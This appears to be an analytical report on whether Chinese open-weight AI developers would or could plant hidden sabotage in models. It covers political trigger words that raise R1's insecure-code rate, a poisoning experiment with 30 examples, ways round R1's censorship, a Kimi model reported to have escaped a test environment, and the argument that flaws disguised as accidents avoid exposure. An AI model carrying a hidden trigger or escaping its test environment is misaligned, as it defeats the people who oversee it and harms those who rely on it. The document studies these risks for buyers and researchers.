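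Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the five non-Chinese models between 0 and 2.8 percent. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. An invented answer like this is worse than a refusal because a reader who doesn't know the subject has no reason to doubt it.

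Regulation is a likely cause of these differences, but not the only possible one. A general lack of ability is a less likely explanation, because the Chinese models behaved much more like the others on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only version released before the Interim Measures took effect, had the lowest refusal rate among the Chinese models. But that is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish causation.

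State media can also reach a model through its training data, without any instruction to the developer. Fortune (2026) described research in Nature that found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset. The article reported evidence that China's controlled information system affects American models too, but none that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them. Choosing an American model reduces this slant but doesn't eliminate it.

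### Attempts to train the slant out

Users can change what the developer taught an open-weight model. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity trained R1 further to answer questions that the model had censored, and released the result as R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues bypassed the censorship without retraining by forcing R1 to begin writing out its reasoning. R1 then answered about 98 percent of the questions it had previously censored.

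Distillation also removed most of the censorship measured in R1. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples from R1. None of the six censored more than 0.3 percent of the questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites the same research as showing that R1's censorship passes to its distilled models, but the measured rates give that claim little support.

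The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports a more pessimistic result. In its tests, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove what it calls information guidance, the Party's practice of steering public opinion by shaping content. The two results may be compatible. Refusals and stock statements are easy to find and train away, but an answer that leaves out one important fact reads like any other, so a company has to know what is missing to remove the slant.

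### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that political words could also make R1's code less secure. Its researchers ran the downloaded model, so the filters on DeepSeek's hosted service could not affect the results. They gave it coding tasks with and without phrases that are politically sensitive in China. Without these phrases, 19 percent of R1's programs had security vulnerabilities. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Party values might have taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its coding.

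An experiment by Naseh and colleagues makes such a side effect more plausible. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores changed little. But the training also unintentionally spread the censorship to other political subjects and led the model to skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions. Nobody has shown that the same process weakened the code R1 writes, so CrowdStrike's explanation remains a hypothesis.

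The cause hardly matters to the operator of a control system in Tibet, because the code is equally insecure either way. The difference of about 8 percentage points would also be hard to spot in normal use, and CrowdStrike found it because its researchers knew which words to try. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need roughly 400 programs with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

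### The 2026 export proposals

Until 2026, the Chinese government's published requirements for these models mostly concerned their output to Chinese users. Officials then began to discuss which models should be available to foreigners.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that the legal scholar Chen Bing made at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would register basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the public, and the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. As of August, none of this was legislation.

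In the autumn, the ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported that the draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading." They also reported that, after the proposal, the internet company Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

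The ministry may not have caused all three decisions, because the developers had reasons of their own. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly that models were approaching the point where their hacking ability could do real harm. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months.

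Alibaba's decision is the weakest evidence of government pressure. The company had already offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considered commercial strategy the most plausible explanation. Alibaba sells cloud computing and earns more when customers run a model on its servers. It resumed publishing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8, which suggests that its policy changes between releases.

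### Compliance with a public rule and a secret order

If the Commerce Ministry's draft did persuade Tencent and Moonshot to change their models, the ministry was able to influence weights that people download worldwide without a new law. It would also mean that developers can reduce one ability while keeping a model competitive at other work. Both points would support the view that a Chinese developer would probably comply with a serious demand from the state, and could carry it out.

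These rules provide much less evidence about whether the state would demand sabotage. Reducing a model's hacking ability makes it less useful to criminals, including those who attack foreign companies. It also protects China's own networks and spares the developer blame for a disaster. An order to put security holes in customers' software would offer the developer none of these benefits, so its willingness to limit hacking ability at the state's request is weak evidence that it would quietly accept such an order.

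The political censorship in R1 is weak evidence of concealed sabotage. A government that had never planted anything would still want R1 to recite the official position on Taiwan, because its published rules call for that. Testers can also use those rules to decide what to ask when checking for censorship, so they don't have to guess at a trigger.

The published rules make one kind of sabotage harder to recognize. If DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write weaker code for Tibetan customers, the results might have looked much like CrowdStrike's, and the company could have blamed the political training it did to follow the rules. A researcher would need DeepSeek's training data and training records to rule out deliberate sabotage.

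## How closely are individual Chinese developers tied to the state?

China's content rules apply to every developer that runs a public chatbot in China, but the developers differ in who owns them, who funded their growth and who buys from them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful open-weight models, including start-ups, a nonprofit institute in Beijing and large companies such as Alibaba.

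### How the state can influence a developer

Ownership is the most visible tie between a developer and the state. A state body may hold an ordinary stake in a developer, or it may hold a "golden share," a stake of about 1 percent that brings a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. In 2021, state-backed investors took a golden share in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and appointed a director. In January 2023, the Financial Times reported that a fund under the internet regulator had taken a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary, and that officials were discussing one in a Tencent unit. The Party has an obvious interest in companies that publish news and video, but Qwen came from Alibaba's cloud business.

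City and provincial governments also run investment funds, partly to attract promising companies to their area. The practice is so widespread that Chen (2026) chose the title *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. An investment gives officials information about a company and some say in its next round of financing. But so many technology companies have taken public money that a buyer learns little from knowing that one of them has.

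Developers have good commercial reasons to accept state money. In *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), Rhodium Group estimated that China's AI build-out was only 15 to 20 percent of American investment, even though it expected Chinese capital spending to double that year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that leading developers absorb heavy losses with support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Meinhardt and colleagues also considered government support substantial, but not the only reason for the developers' success.

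Local governments usually subsidize computing with vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting AI chips. Developers differ in how much they depend on chips in China. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems on its processors, while Alibaba and Moonshot rely more on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This makes Moonshot vulnerable to decisions by the US government as well as the Chinese government. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

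The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organization wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the Party committee considers major decisions before the board does. Its role in private companies varies, and outsiders can seldom see it. Nearly every large developer has such a committee, so its existence does not help a buyer compare developers.

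Military and police contracts give a developer a customer it would not want to offend, and can put some of its engineers under secrecy rules. Travel controls affect individual employees more directly. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. An engineer who cannot leave China is easier to pressure and has fewer chances to tell anyone abroad about it.

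Officials can also apply pressure informally. They approve share sales, grant licenses and open investigations, so an executive may do what officials want before they ask. Officials can use recognition to influence executives as well. When Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in February 2025, the guests included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, along with Jack Ma of Alibaba and Pony Ma of Tencent.

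### What the American lists measure

An American company needs a license to export controlled technology, such as advanced chips, to a firm on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The listing does not stop the company from downloading the firm's models.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) mainly affects government purchasing. The Pentagon can list a company if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States and the department judges that it contributes to China's military or defense industrial base (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*). A ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect on June 30, 2026, and further purchasing restrictions follow in 2027.

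A company can therefore be missing from the Pentagon's list simply because it does not operate in the United States. The Pentagon removed ten entities in June 2026 after deciding that they did not operate there, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List*. The removals did not require any change in the entities' relations with the Chinese military.

The grounds for inclusion can also be thin. The Pentagon added Alibaba that month because of its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*. The Pentagon argued that Alibaba's commercial activities supported the defense industrial base even without a direct relationship with the military. The ministry oversees China's whole technology industry, so the same argument could cover almost any large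 developer. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened legal action, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). A similar challenge succeeded in 2021, when a federal court overturned the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi for lack of adequate evidence, according to Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge War Department to List Chinese Tech Firms* (2025).

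### Seven developers compared

Much of the evidence about military work comes from procurement notices, in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, described what it wanted to buy. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes the notices that the two House committees collected. In the table below, "documented" means company disclosures, business records, official lists or procurement notices support the entry. "Alleged" means American officials or legislators have made the claim, and "denied" means the company has publicly disputed it. Entries marked "general allegation" rest only on the House committees' general claim about state support for leading developers.

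| Developer | Ownership | State money | Government or military work | American lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Documented: grew out of Tsinghua University; shares trade in Hong Kong | Documented: investments by city-owned funds | Documented: PLA notice asked for its GLM models. Alleged: contact with a military cyber unit | Documented: Entity List since January 2025. Denied: the grounds for listing |
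| DeepSeek | Documented: began with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer | Alleged: links to state-sponsored research infrastructure | Documented: PLA notices asked for its models. Alleged: willing support for military and intelligence work | No listing reported by mid-2026; legislators have asked the Pentagon to add it |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Documented: shares trade in New York and Hong Kong; state fund has a golden share in a media subsidiary | General allegation | Documented: PLA notices asked for Qwen. Alleged: help for military operations against American targets. Denied: both this and military ties in general | Documented: Pentagon list since June 2026 |
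| Moonshot (Kimi) | Documented: private; Alibaba held about 36 percent in 2024 | General allegation | Documented: PLA notice asked for Kimi | No listing reported by mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | Documented: shares trade in Hong Kong; Alibaba and Tencent have invested | General allegation | Documented: PLA notice asked for its models | No listing reported by mid-2026 |
| StepFun | Documented: private; Tencent has invested | Documented: investment by a Shanghai state-owned company in 2024 | Not among the developers in the reported PLA notices | No listing reported by mid-2026 |
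| Tencent | Documented: shares trade in Hong Kong; the Dutch-listed investor Prosus is the largest shareholder | General allegation | Alleged: aids the Chinese military. Denied: called its listing a mistake | Documented: Pentagon list since January 2025 |

The developers with state funding are not always the ones accused of helping the military. StepFun took money from a state-owned investor but does not appear in the reported military notices. DeepSeek began with private money, but American officials have accused it of willingly helping the military. Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in several of the start-ups that compete with them, so the developers are not fully separate from one another.

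The military notices show which models the PLA wanted, but they are poor evidence of a relationship with the developers. In May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project that would use DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to develop software on an internal network without internet access. It could download all four without contacting the companies. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, and they told the House committees that they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. Few people would call Meta a Chinese military supplier, although Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama.

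### Z.ai and the military cyber unit

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai outside China, has the most substantial public record of state ties among the start-ups. Researchers from Tsinghua University, a leading state university, founded it in 2019. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together put in about 1.8 billion yuan. Its other backers have included Alibaba, Tencent and a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

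When the Commerce Department placed Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, it said the company advanced China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department's public notice did not include the underlying evidence, so buyers had to decide how far to trust the department.

In November 2026, the House committees alleged in an annex to their report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. According to IANS, they had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

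American intelligence reports usually use "moderate confidence" for information that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough to justify more certainty. The committees may have used the phrase in that sense. The report relies partly on classified briefings (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), so secret evidence could make the allegation stronger or weaker than it looks in public.

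If the visits happened as described, they are better evidence of a tie than a purchasing notice, because the bureau could have downloaded GLM without a visit. The visitors may have sought help adapting the model, which the PLA had wanted on a military office network since at least October 2024. They may also have been interested in its hacking ability. The committees write that NIST, the American standards agency, called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

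In both explanations, the military is a customer that wants GLM to work well. Either would justify concern about what the PLA could do with Zhipu's help, but neither implies that Zhipu weakened the copy an American company downloads. Still, a cyber espionage unit with contacts at a developer can ask for a model to be weakened more easily and quietly than a unit without them. The visits therefore make sabotage of GLM somewhat more likely. Evidence of what the visitors wanted, such as a contract or a change in training that followed a visit, would allow a much firmer judgment.

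### DeepSeek and the claim of military support

DeepSeek, by contrast, did not need a city government's money to get started, because profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its early research. Liang Wenfeng cofounded High-Flyer, which used computer models to trade Chinese shares and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before he started DeepSeek in 2023. But High-Flyer operates under Chinese financial regulators, who could make it harder for the fund to operate without owning any of DeepSeek.

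A House Select Committee report in April 2025 portrayed DeepSeek as much closer to the state. According to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, the report tied the company to a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the provincial government helped establish. The South Asian Herald lists further findings, including that DeepSeek's owner had direct links to the Communist Party and that its founder was ideologically aligned with "Xi Jinping Thought." Almost any successful Hangzhou company operates under similar conditions. Many Chinese technology companies work near a government-sponsored laboratory, and an entrepreneur's public agreement with Xi may be ordinary prudence.

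The same report connected DeepSeek's infrastructure to ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States has barred from its telecommunications market. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* notes that DeepSeek's login page contained code linked to China Mobile. That matters only to users of the hosted service, since the downloaded weights do not include the login page.

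In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organizations, and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement data.

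Nine legislators made a similar case that December in a letter asking the Pentagon to list DeepSeek. They cited procurement documents from April to October 2025 in which the PLA requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. They also described police systems that used the models to analyze faces, vehicles and crowds. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had reported defense contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, according to Republic World.

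Later notices were more explicit about military purposes. One from July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practice on simulated networks, and called for support with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration." The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used the model.

These documents are good evidence that Chinese forces want DeepSeek's technology, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek itself supplies it. If a PLA hospital asks for a records system that runs on DeepSeek, a software contractor can install the public weights and keep the whole payment. More notices wouldn't solve this problem, because a popular free model would appear in many of them even if its developer supplied nothing. The official's statement about services to PLA research institutions matters most because services require the company's participation.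 A contract DeepSeek signed or an invoice it sent would support the claim directly.

The American government has nevertheless treated DeepSeek more strictly than its competitors in one respect. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that a Department of Homeland Security order has already excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian systems. The House chairmen want to extend federal restrictions to all Chinese-developed models.

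### Should closer ties mean less trust?

The chairmen's proposal makes sense if the Party can use any Chinese company whenever it likes. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that it can, because no Chinese company has the legal or political standing to refuse a Party request, so the state can use any of them as an instrument of its power. On this view, a buyer who chooses Moonshot over Zhipu because Zhipu has more government shareholders gains very little safety.

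Like Clarke's, Remler's argument is mostly about whether a company would comply if asked, but ties to the state can also affect whether it is asked. An intelligence officer needs to know which engineers control the training data, which of them will keep quiet, and whether the request is technically possible. Existing contracts and regular visits make these things easier to learn. So even if every developer would obey an order, some could be more likely to receive one. Remler acknowledges that practical friction slows the military's adoption of commercial technology.

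Preferring developers with few visible state ties could steer buyers toward a developer that is more useful to a saboteur. An intelligence service that wanted to reach foreign companies would look for a model that those companies use and trust. Zhipu is on the Entity List and has reportedly had military visitors, which invites scrutiny, while a popular developer with a clean record would attract less suspicion. How much this matters depends on whether existing contacts are more useful to the service than a good reputation abroad, and nobody outside the service knows.

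Past disputes between Chinese technology companies and the government give Remler's position some support. In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that companies affiliated with Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan records to a credit agency backed by the central bank. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin, and then ordered the company to restructure. By September 2021 Ant's consumer-lending service was sharing its records with the central bank's own credit system.

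The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although the internet regulator had reportedly suggested a delay. Within days the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi later left the exchange and was fined about 8 billion yuan.

Neither company could resist once the government made the matter a priority. But obtaining the loan records took about two years, and both disputes became public. A secret change to a model would require skilled employees to cooperate quickly and discreetly, and a developer that argues first is poorly suited to that.

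After the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Officials evidently accepted technical failure as a reason for switching back. It is unclear whether they would have accepted a plain refusal. The request also served an openly announced industrial policy, unlike an order to harm customers.

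The most useful evidence would be a case in which a security agency made a request of an AI developer and the outcome became known, perhaps through a former employee or a leaked document. If a developer with few state ties had refused to alter a model and gone unpunished, buyers would have a good reason to distinguish between companies, but if it had complied as quickly as one with state shareholders and military customers, Remler's view would be much stronger. A single case would not settle this, because Alibaba has more money, lawyers and foreign shareholders than StepFun and might be able to delay a request that StepFun could not. No such request to any of the seven developers is publicly known.

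## Would the commercial cost deter a developer from planting hidden behavior?

Even a developer that could not refuse an order from the Chinese state to plant hidden behavior would have a strong commercial reason to fear such an order. Its customers run models they cannot fully inspect, and one proven case of planted behavior could turn them against every model it had released. On this argument, a developer that depends on worldwide adoption would never sabotage a model by choice and would resist anyone who asked it to.

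### What a developer would lose

Chinese developers give their weights away and earn money from related services. Zhipu took in 954 million yuan ($142 million) in the first half of 2026. According to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), 86.5 percent of that came from its open platform and API, the paid service through which customers' software sends requests to Zhipu's models. Customers who pay by the request can leave quickly. By August, Zhipu's annual recurring revenue, a yearly figure projected from current sales, had reached $1.6 billion. MiniMax reported $800 million, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*.

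Alibaba earns money from Qwen less directly. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the free model as a way to draw customers to Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in new infrastructure. A scandal over Qwen could also drive away some of Alibaba's cloud customers.

Licence fees are a newer source of income. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Webster reports that Alibaba has followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue that outside companies earn from running Alibaba's models. A cloud company would be unlikely to keep paying for a model that its customers were afraid to use.

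Zhipu and MiniMax also have public shareholders. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share, which valued it at $6.6 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO*. In June its market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). By December 1 its share price had fallen 87 percent from its peak, to HK$379.20, and the company was worth about HK$185 billion ($24 billion), according to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), an article on an investor site.

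MiniMax's shares had traded as high as HK$1,330 by early June, according to 经济参考报's *智谱、Minimax双双纳入恒生科技指数* (2026). Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026) gives a price of HK$314 in late August. At that price, the company is worth about $14 billion, based on the share count in its October exchange filing.

Zhipu's shareholders lost roughly $100 billion on paper in six months, although no one had found planted behavior in its models. Its share price is too unstable to estimate what a scandal would cost, but the company needs its investors' confidence. It lost about 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. It also owes 20.1 billion yuan (about $3 billion) on bonds due in 2027, according to its filing *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). Bondholders can exchange the bonds for shares at HK$892.50 each, more than twice the December 1 price. Unless the shares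 recover, Zhipu will have to repay or refinance the debt, and a sabotage scandal would make either difficult.

Some developers have more to lose than others. MiniMax earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China and had customers in more than 200 countries and regions (陳, 2026, *海外市場爆發！年收暴增159%、毛利翻四倍 MINIMAX今在港股早盤勁揚逾16%*). Zhipu mainly served Chinese institutions when it listed, and a state-owned Chinese company has little reason to drop a supplier for harming Americans. DeepSeek has no listed shares, and Meinhardt and colleagues found estimates of its value in late 2025 ranging from $1 billion to $150 billion.

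Lawsuits would probably add little to these losses. DeepSeek's R1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 use the MIT licence, which disclaims any warranty, although a court might not accept that as a defence for deliberate harm. According to a commentary from CEPA, an American think tank, disputes over some Chinese developers' own licences would go to Chinese courts.

### Would one proven case ruin a developer?

Huawei is the nearest precedent. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. Suspicion alone was enough for Congress to pay to remove the company's equipment from American networks. But Huawei is still the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, because many other countries kept buying from it. A proven case would have hurt it more, though perhaps not enough to drive it out of countries where the alternative was much more expensive.

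Chinese AI developers may lose customers even without proof of sabotage. Cursor, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk," according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, also develops the competing Grok models, so security may not be the only motive.

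Departures like this weaken the deterrent, because a developer protects its reputation when it expects honest conduct to keep its customers. If American companies and agencies drop every Chinese model regardless of how its developer behaves, the developer has fewer American customers to lose by cheating. The House committees' proposal to exclude all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contracts would reduce the government's exposure to sabotage, but it would also remove federal business as a reward for honest conduct.

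### How likely does exposure have to be?

Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers the planted behavior and convincingly traces it to the developer. Let *L* be what the developer would then lose, and *G* what it would gain from the sabotage. A developer that weighs average outcomes is deterred when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is $20 billion, about what Zhipu's shareholders would lose if its December 1 market value fell by 85 percent. If *p* is 1 percent, the expected loss is $200 million, so the developer should turn down an offer of $100 million but accept one of $300 million. If *p* is 20 percent, the expected loss is $4 billion, and few intelligence agencies would pay that much to compromise one model. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2 million, which an agency could easily afford.

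Executives who feared ruin might refuse even when the average outcome favored accepting. Still, the result depends mostly on *p*, which nobody has measured. The values of *p* in this example differ by a factor of 2,000, while the swings in Zhipu's share price would change *L* about fivefold.

The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss security problems in Chinese models, which implies that *p* is low. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy" and suspects that evaluations may miss such problems in any AI system. If he is right, fear of exposure is a weak deterrent for American developers too.

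Customers can make sabotage less attractive without detecting it. DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping safeguards. If those safeguards block a harmful action, the saboteur gains nothing from it, so *G* falls even if nobody recognizes the action as deliberate.

The risk of exposure also grows over time, since researchers can return to published weights with better methods. If the chance of exposure were 1 percent each year, the chance of being exposed within ten years would be almost 10 percent. That probably overstates the danger to the developer, since researchers lose interest in old models. An executive also may not worry much about a scandal ten years away.

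The commercial deterrent and the lack of any known sabotage both depend on how easily outsiders can find planted behavior, so a buyer should not count them as separate reassurances.

### When a flaw looks like an accident

Exposure requires someone to find the flaw and then show that it was deliberate. If the chance of finding it is 10 percent, and the chance of then proving intent is also 10 percent, the chance of exposure, *p*, is 1 percent. A careful saboteur would choose a flaw that ordinary training could have produced, such as a missing login check.

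In one ambiguous case, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code after politically sensitive prompts. Nobody has established the cause, and Americans went on using Chinese models. According to Uren, 60 percent of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those were Chinese.

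A developer can still lose some customers over an unexplained flaw, as Huawei's experience suggests. The loss would be smaller than *L* but more likely, because it doesn't require proof of intent.

### When someone else takes the gain

The inequality assumes that one party weighs both the gain and the loss. If the state orders the sabotage, an intelligence agency gets the access while the developer's shareholders bear the cost of exposure. The developer also has to consider what the state would do if it refused. Let *C* be the expected cost of refusing, such as a blocked share sale or a criminal investigation. The developer now has a reason to refuse only when

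*p* × *L* > *G* + *C*.

Under the earlier figures, obeying has an expected cost of $200 million. If refusing carries a 10 percent chance of a $5 billion punishment, its expected cost is $500 million, so the developer does better to obey even if the state pays it nothing. An executive could easily imagine a loss on that scale after regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale in 2020.

An intelligence agency that controls a developer can ignore much of the commercial risk of planting hidden behavior. Secret access can also last for decades, as it did when the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

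An individual engineer who secretly alters the training data risks her job and perhaps her freedom, but she does not bear a $20 billion loss. Share awards give employees some stake in the company's reputation. Zhipu's unvested awards covered about 1.2 million shares at the end of November, worth roughly $58 million at the December 1 price. Each employee's portion is unlikely to outweigh a threat from a state security officer.

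Commercial risk protects against an engineer acting alone only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to supervise her. The company could require two people to approve changes to training data, keep records that nobody can secretly edit, and test each model before release. These controls would also help if an agency had recruited an employee without telling the company, but not if the company's leadership had agreed to cooperate.

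### Would a war remove the deterrent?

In a war between China and the United States, Chinese developers might lose their American customers at once. A scandal would then cost them little more, so *L* would be close to zero. *G* could be very large, because disabling an electricity company's software could be worth a great deal to the Chinese military.

War removes the commercial cost of using planted behavior, but the developer would have to plant it in peacetime, before users downloaded the model. If anyone discovered it before the war began, the developer could lose customers.

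Suppose planted behavior would be worth $50 billion to the Chinese state in a war, and the chance of war while customers still use the model is 1 percent. The behavior's expected value is then $500 million, more than the $200 million expected loss. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected value falls to $50 million, less than the loss. Companies replace their models often, so a state preparing for a war at an unknown date would have to compromise one release after another, risking exposure each time.

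### What would Beijing lose?

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argue that open release is a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite an order from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence." They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding."

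*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how adoption can sustain itself. Low prices and published weights bring in users, whose work helps developers improve the models, which then attract more users. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 models from Qwen.

The evidence that Beijing planned the open-weight strategy is weaker than the evidence that it benefits from it. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the government had helped open-weight models mostly through favorable general conditions. The developers also had commercial reasons to publish their weights. But proven sabotage would endanger the strategy whether Beijing designed it or adopted it once it worked.

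The Chinese government could also lose more than the developer would. If someone proved that Zhipu had sabotaged GLM, buyers would also suspect Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, since all three companies operate under the same government. Zhipu has no commercial reason to care about its competitors' losses, but the government has reason to. Webster suggests that a cyber disaster involving a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, and compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid. He was considering misuse by outsiders, and deliberate sabotage by a developer would presumably do more damage.

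An intelligence agency would get the access, while commerce officials and the city funds that own Zhipu shares would face the consequences of a scandal. National leaders who weighed all these interests might reject a plan that appealed to the agency. How much this protects foreign buyers depends on whether the agency would need the leaders' permission, which outsiders don't know.

### Does dependence make sabotage more tempting?

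Sharma argues that Huawei gave China power because customers could not easily replace it as a supplier, and that backdoors played no part. Countries that build on Chinese AI models would similarly depend on the next release. Beijing could pressure them by withholding it, which would require no sabotage and leave nothing hidden for researchers to find. If Beijing wants only economic pressure, planting hidden behavior would risk that leverage for very little gain.

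However, a developer cannot steal a company's secrets or disable a power grid by withholding a release. A backdoor might serve those purposes, but only if people use the model, and more users would mean more potential victims. They would also mean more customers to lose and more people who might notice something wrong, so it isn't obvious that popularity alone would make sabotage more attractive.

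The threat of losing customers deters a developer less when those customers depend on its model and can't switch quickly. If a hospital could switch models in a week, a scandal would cost the developer a customer almost immediately. If switching took three years, the hospital might have to keep paying the developer after learning of the sabotage. The developer would lose less, and the saboteur would have longer to exploit the access. American carriers have had similar trouble leaving Huawei, and were still removing its equipment six years after Congress first funded the work.

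Sharma considers dependence on Chinese models still shallow, because a government ministry could switch to an American model within a few months. The developers of Southeast Asia's leading regional models have kept their ability to switch by building on both American and Chinese models.

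## Are open weights a practical means of sabotage for a state?

A government can spy on foreign companies or disrupt their work without an AI model. Chinese state hackers, for example, have broken into foreign networks for years. Even if a developer would obey any order and accept the commercial risk, officials might prefer another method because published weights are awkward to use for sabotage.

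### What makes open weights awkward for a saboteur

A self-hosted model cannot send information back to its developer. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a saboteur doesn't learn which companies run the model, whether the trigger ever appeared, or whether the harmful output had any effect.

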